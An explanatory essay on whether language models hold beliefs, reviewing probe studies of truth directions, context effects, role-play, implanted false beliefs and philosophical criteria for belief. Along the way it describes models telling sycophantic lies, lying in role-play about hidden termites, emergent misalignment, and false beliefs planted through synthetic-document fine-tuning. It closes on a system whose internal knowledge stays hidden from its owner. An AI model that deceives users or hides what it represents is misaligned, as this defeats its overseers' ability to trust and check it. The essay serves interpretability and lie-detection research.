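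In one test, the model answered a science question, then faced the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instructions and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would get these cases backwards and score near 0, while a probe that tracked whether the model was following instructions would score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither explanation.

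I would be careful with the word "lie" in the sycophancy test. → 

A model that changes its answer after being given an apparent expert's opinion may have treated that opinion as evidence, as a person might. It would then represent the new answer as true, so a truth probe should not flag that answer.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, and that a probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of the two kinds. After they removed the general directions from the activations, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

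The joint probe's success is limited evidence for a shared direction, because a probe can classify two domains correctly even when they have no direction in common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model puts factual truths at (1, 0) and falsehoods at (−1, 0), and puts honest answers to a pushy user at (0, 1) and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). The two domains use perpendicular directions, yet a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four groups correctly. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because their general direction failed to steer the model. When they added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, the specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

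Those effects are far smaller than the ones Marks and Tegmark reported, but the tasks were different. Marks and Tegmark had the model classify a statement in the prompt as true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer to a question it preferred. A direction could largely determine whether the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE" and still have little to do with how it recalls an answer. The results fit several overlapping directions better than a single one, though for plain statements of fact in larger models, the directions overlap enough that one captures most of the difference between true and false.

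### True according to the context

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a next-word predictor would separate true statements from false ones. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later began to separate true statements from false ones. This improved its predictions, because a false statement made further false statements more likely. If this explanation is right, truth is useful to a model partly as information about the text it is processing, so the surrounding text should affect how the model separates true from false.

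In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured that effect by placing a premise before the statement under test. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports the claim that its shortest days are in December. They trained a probe on Llama 2 7B using statements without premises, then tested it with premises added. The probe's average output was 0.50 for statements on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. The premises therefore shifted the model's representations along a direction found without any context.

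Replacing the premise with random characters also shifted this probe's output by about as much as the real premise did, though not consistently in the right direction. Training with premises roughly halved this sensitivity to irrelevant text. *How Context Shapes Truth*, a 2026 paper, reports that relevant context changes truth representations more than random context does in most cases, so the sensitivity to context isn't all noise.

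 In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), adding context also generally widened the gap between true and false statements.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of a premise towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, without changing the text. The probe's output fell by up to about ten percentage points for statements that followed from the premise, and rose for statements that contradicted it. The position of one statement along the direction therefore helps determine the position of the next, as it should if the model draws inferences from what it represents as true.

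The lie-detection test in *Truth is Universal* also depended on context. LLaMA3-8B played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asked about bugs. A probe trained on plain factual statements distinguished the model's lies from its honest replies with 94% accuracy. The termites exist only in the prompt, so the probe was apparently tracking what was true in the scenario. The test included only 104 clear-cut replies, and the prompts that encouraged lying were worded differently from the others, which may have helped the probe.

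Role-play is a harder test when the character's beliefs contradict facts the model has learned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled their truth probes so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1.

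Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but barely changed how it represented these claims. Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest used 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, also trained the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and to describe itself as the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They also challenged each model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

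| Fine-tuning | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's figures come from different claims, and its shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the perpetrators. Even so, the table shows that behaviour alone can be misleading. The model with Open Character Training defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, but its truth representation moved less than half as far.

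The probes have a weakness here too, because they may be responding partly to how plausible a claim sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After the lightest training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, well above the average falsehood, although the training had added only 0.05. The aether, for example, was respectable physics for a long time, and much of a model's training text presents it that way.

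*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that earlier probes failed to detect falsehoods that models produced in role-play, and that each failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. A new probe did separate falsehoods from factual answers in role-play, which suggests that models still carry information about truth there, even if the older probes miss it.

"True according to this context" therefore describes only some of the results. A model's truth representations seem to depend on the prompt when it supplies information the model could not otherwise have, such as whether an imaginary house has termites. But when a character's beliefs conflict with well-documented facts, these representations mostly still match the facts, unless further training changes them.

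## When does an internal state count as a belief in the everyday sense?

A researcher might find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones on several subjects, and moving the activations along it might change the model's answers about what is true. Whether to call this belief depends partly on what we use the word for. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want the state to play roughly the role in the model that belief plays in a person, and also to be useful to people who study the model, so a state that worked like belief but couldn't be measured would not qualify. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

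### The four criteria

Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes from the state is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have learned the answers. A test should therefore include statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The criterion is there because beliefs should help explain success. If a model's internal marks for truth were mostly wrong and its performance didn't suffer, calling them beliefs would explain nothing. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly thought that to interpret a stranger whose language you don't speak, you have to start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. David Lewis thought we should allow her the mistakes we would have made with her evidence. That is arguably fairer to a model, since its developers could train it only on falsehoods, but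 Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether an internal state is a belief. A probe that detects what people commonly believe would pass as easily as one that detects truth, and the early supervised probes stopped being accurate when statements were negated.

Coherence requires the probe's scores to fit together as beliefs should. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same scene, so they should get the same score. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". If the scores are degrees of confidence, they should obey the rules of probability. For example, if the Paris claim scores 0.9 and the Proust claim 0.8, the joint claim has to score between 0.7 and 0.8. It can't be more probable than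 either claim alone, and the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Researchers can check whether a model's scores are coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a consistent fiction is as coherent as the truth. Contrast-consistent search relied on a form of coherence, and it sometimes found the opinions of Alice, a character in the prompt, instead of the truth.

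Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects, whether the statements concern cities, numbers or the qualities that make someone good at a job. A direction that indicated truth for cities but falsehood for numbers would not meet this requirement, because it would have to be read in two ways. This criterion has the most to do with researchers' convenience. Training a probe requires known answers, so researchers who needed a new probe for every subject could not find out what a model believes about unsettled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity depends on the tools available. A model may represent the truth of "A and B" at a later layer than the truth of A, but the representation would still count as uniform if a method could predict which layer to read.

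The use criterion requires the model to draw on the state, as a person draws on a belief, when it works out what to write. This is easy to test for grammar. If the representation of "people" is changed from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. Belief is harder to test, because what someone does also depends on what she wants. Having more true beliefs helps both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two write different things. Experimenters have mostly avoided this problem by asking the model to judge statements true or false, a narrow test of use in which it is obvious how changing a belief should change the answer.

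### Is there still too little behaviour to go on?

Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 reason for looking inside a language model is now out of date. They wrote that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs, since it did not plan over the long term and could only output probabilities for the next token. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe systems that search the web, work in coding environments and send emails. When a model opens a file to look for a bug, finds nothing and tries another file, its behaviour gives an observer the kind of evidence that we use to judge what people believe.

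In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles that differ in graded attributes. They compare the attribute a model reports as most important with the pattern in its choices, to find out whether the choices have a systematic structure or the model is only imitating the way people give reasons.

More behavioural evidence still has to be interpreted. Wilder observes in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if you attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A model that deletes the wrong file may have believed the file was redundant, or it may have wanted to do damage. To choose between these explanations, you need a standard for how beliefs, preferences and actions should fit together, even though neither people nor models fully meet it. Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin therefore use simple tasks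 modelled on statistical decision theory, which makes the standard explicit. Probing a model's internal states could still help to decide between rival explanations of the same behaviour, but a shortage of behaviour to study is no longer the reason to do it.

Friedman and Duede think behaviour should be studied first, and they borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing how they distort the fish's electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body, until they watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

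### Applying the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates by adding its contribution, and attention heads are the separate units that make up a layer's attention mechanism.

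Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by testing probes across datasets and by using calibrated probes, for which about 70% of the statements scored at 0.7, for example, are true. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

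The moderate coherence is a significant problem, even though coherence is only one of four criteria, because a state that responds to how plausible a sentence sounds could still be accurate and influence the output. Coherence is the criterion that tests whether the score depends on the situation a sentence describes rather than on its wording. The uniformity result needs the same caution as the joint probe of Ying and colleagues, which may have combined unrelated directions.

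Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, approached the problem from the other side. They gave models false beliefs and measured how deep these went. Their 24 falsehoods ranged from believable news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and they implanted most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- Prompting put the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective.
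- Mechanistic editing made targeted changes to the parts of the network associated with a fact.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the falsehoods was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims.

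| Method | Applied the claim in related tasks | Kept it under challenge | Standard probe read it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods. A model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a passage.

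Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues let another model, Qwen 3 32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it seldom abandoned its claim. They count this resistance as a sign of depth, and it does show more depth than dropping the claim at the first objection. But we also expect beliefs to respond to good arguments, and here all the good arguments were against the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models no incentive to question what they already hold.

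The standard probe could not distinguish a prompted claim from a deeply implanted one, so the researchers also tried a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 claims and tested them on the one left out. This method should find any single direction that marks the implanted falsehoods as false. The probes classified most of those falsehoods as false. The exceptions had all been implanted through synthetic documents. They were all of the synthetic-document claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

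Finding a direction that separates the implanted falsehoods doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede object that probes can't tell whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it. Philosophers, following Michael Bratman, use "acceptance" to mean treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. For example, a barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled during a trial while privately doubting it. An accepted claim could meet much the same criteria as a belief, because it also guides behaviour, can concern any subject and has to fit reasonably well with other accepted claims. The usual distinction is that belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence,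 whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

Intervention experiments don't answer the objection by themselves. Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model labelled statements true or false by moving its activations along a truth direction, but removing the barrister's working assumption would also change her conduct.

A more informative test would change a model's purpose without changing its evidence, and the role-play experiments came close to doing that. A prompt to play Darwin gives a model a reason to assert the errors of his time but no new evidence for them. The model's statements changed but its truth representations barely did, as you would expect if the representations were closer to belief and the statements were only part of a performance.

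The prompting results in Slocum and colleagues seem to show that a probe can fail to distinguish acceptance from belief. After a convincing prompt, the probe classified a falsehood as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged, which suggests the model had only accepted it. However, these prompts tried to persuade the model rather than instruct it to play a part, so it may have briefly believed the claim on poor evidence and changed its mind when it met better evidence. The results of the harder test fit acceptance somewhat better. The researchers examined one probe from that test and found that some of the features it relied on were associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent certain implanted claims much as it represents suppositions.

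Friedman and Duede are right that one reading from one prompt cannot settle the matter. But they are too pessimistic about what probes can add, because comparing a probe's readings across many contexts is one way to do the testing they call for. None of these experiments varied the consequences of being wrong. Doing so would be a more direct test, since higher stakes should change what a model accepts but not what it believes. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself.

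### Does folk psychology need a representation inside?

Some philosophers take the evidence to vindicate folk psychology, at least as applied to language models. Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of, and the minimal version requires relatively little of that role. How persuasive this is depends on how much you think the role involves. Psychofunctionalists define the role using the science of human minds, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that they may not attribute beliefs to systems whose internal workings differ so much from ours.

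Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), separate representation from action. They are confident that language models have representations, and argue that the models meet the conditions set by several rival theories, including that internal states carry information about the world and help cause the output. Their main example is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

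Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, which matters because beliefs explain behaviour only in combination with desires. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Language agents, which combine a model with a written record of its observations, goals and plans, may meet the everyday standard for belief. *AI Wellbeing* argues that they have beliefs and desires on several theories, including Jerry Fodor's, which requires states that have content, cause behaviour and broadly follow the generalisations of folk psychology. An agent's plan is written in plain English and affects what the agent does next. If that is enough for belief, the agent's beliefs are sentences in a memory file, and whether the model's activations contain a truth direction hardly affects whether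 the agent has beliefs.

The case against vindication is strongest if models track truth piecemeal, with one mechanism for cities and an unrelated one for arithmetic. "The model believes it" would then be a single label for many different things. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. An apparent patchwork can also result from the terms researchers choose. Friedman and Duede point out that results in the Othello work differed greatly depending on whether researchers described the game in terms of black and white or in terms of the player whose turn it was.

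In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items, so that one belief rather than another can cause an action. They described a small network trained to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Its connections stored all the statements together, so no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs of the kind folk psychology describes.

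Truth directions supply part of what they thought was missing. When a large model processes a sentence, its activations have a particular position along the truth direction, and researchers can shift that position to change whether the model treats the sentence as true. The knowledge stored in the weights still looks hard to separate into individual beliefs, since mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact and missed the others. But it isn't clear that folk psychology requires beliefs to be more separable than this, since a person who came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would also have to revise her views about ovens, burns and recipes.

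Beliefs may also be fragmented, so that a person or a model relies on different ones in different contexts. Someone may type a PIN correctly at a cash machine but be unable to recite it at home. The model that used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a critique may be another example. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can answer a factual question the same way every time, then quickly stop giving that answer when the context changes slightly. Fragmentation makes it easier to reconcile inconsistent behaviour with belief, perhaps too easy, because one can always invent another fragment to explain a new inconsistency. The idea is useful only if the context lets you predict which answer the model will give.

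On some accounts of belief, a model could have beliefs even if a thorough search found nothing inside it that met the four criteria. Decision theorists infer beliefs from choices. If someone chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true, she considers P more likely, and enough consistent choices of this kind reveal her degrees of belief. Interpretationists such as Davidson likewise attribute beliefs when doing so makes the best sense of what someone says and does. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the uniformity criterion, in particular, goes against the spirit of these accounts.

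An interpretationist would still be wrong to attribute beliefs to a model if no reasonable set of beliefs and goals predicted its behaviour any better than a list of its past outputs. An unsuccessful probe would not be enough to show this, because the evidence would come from the model's behaviour.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the systems we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, so we can attribute quasi-beliefs without settling whether the system really has the beliefs. On his view, the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware, so two conversations with the same model could involve two quasi-agents with different quasi-beliefs.

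The term lets people describe and predict what a chatbot does without first agreeing on a theory of mind. It is less useful to the owner of the SmartVault, because if the system internally represents that the diamond is gone but nothing it does shows this, she can't find out by interpreting its behaviour.
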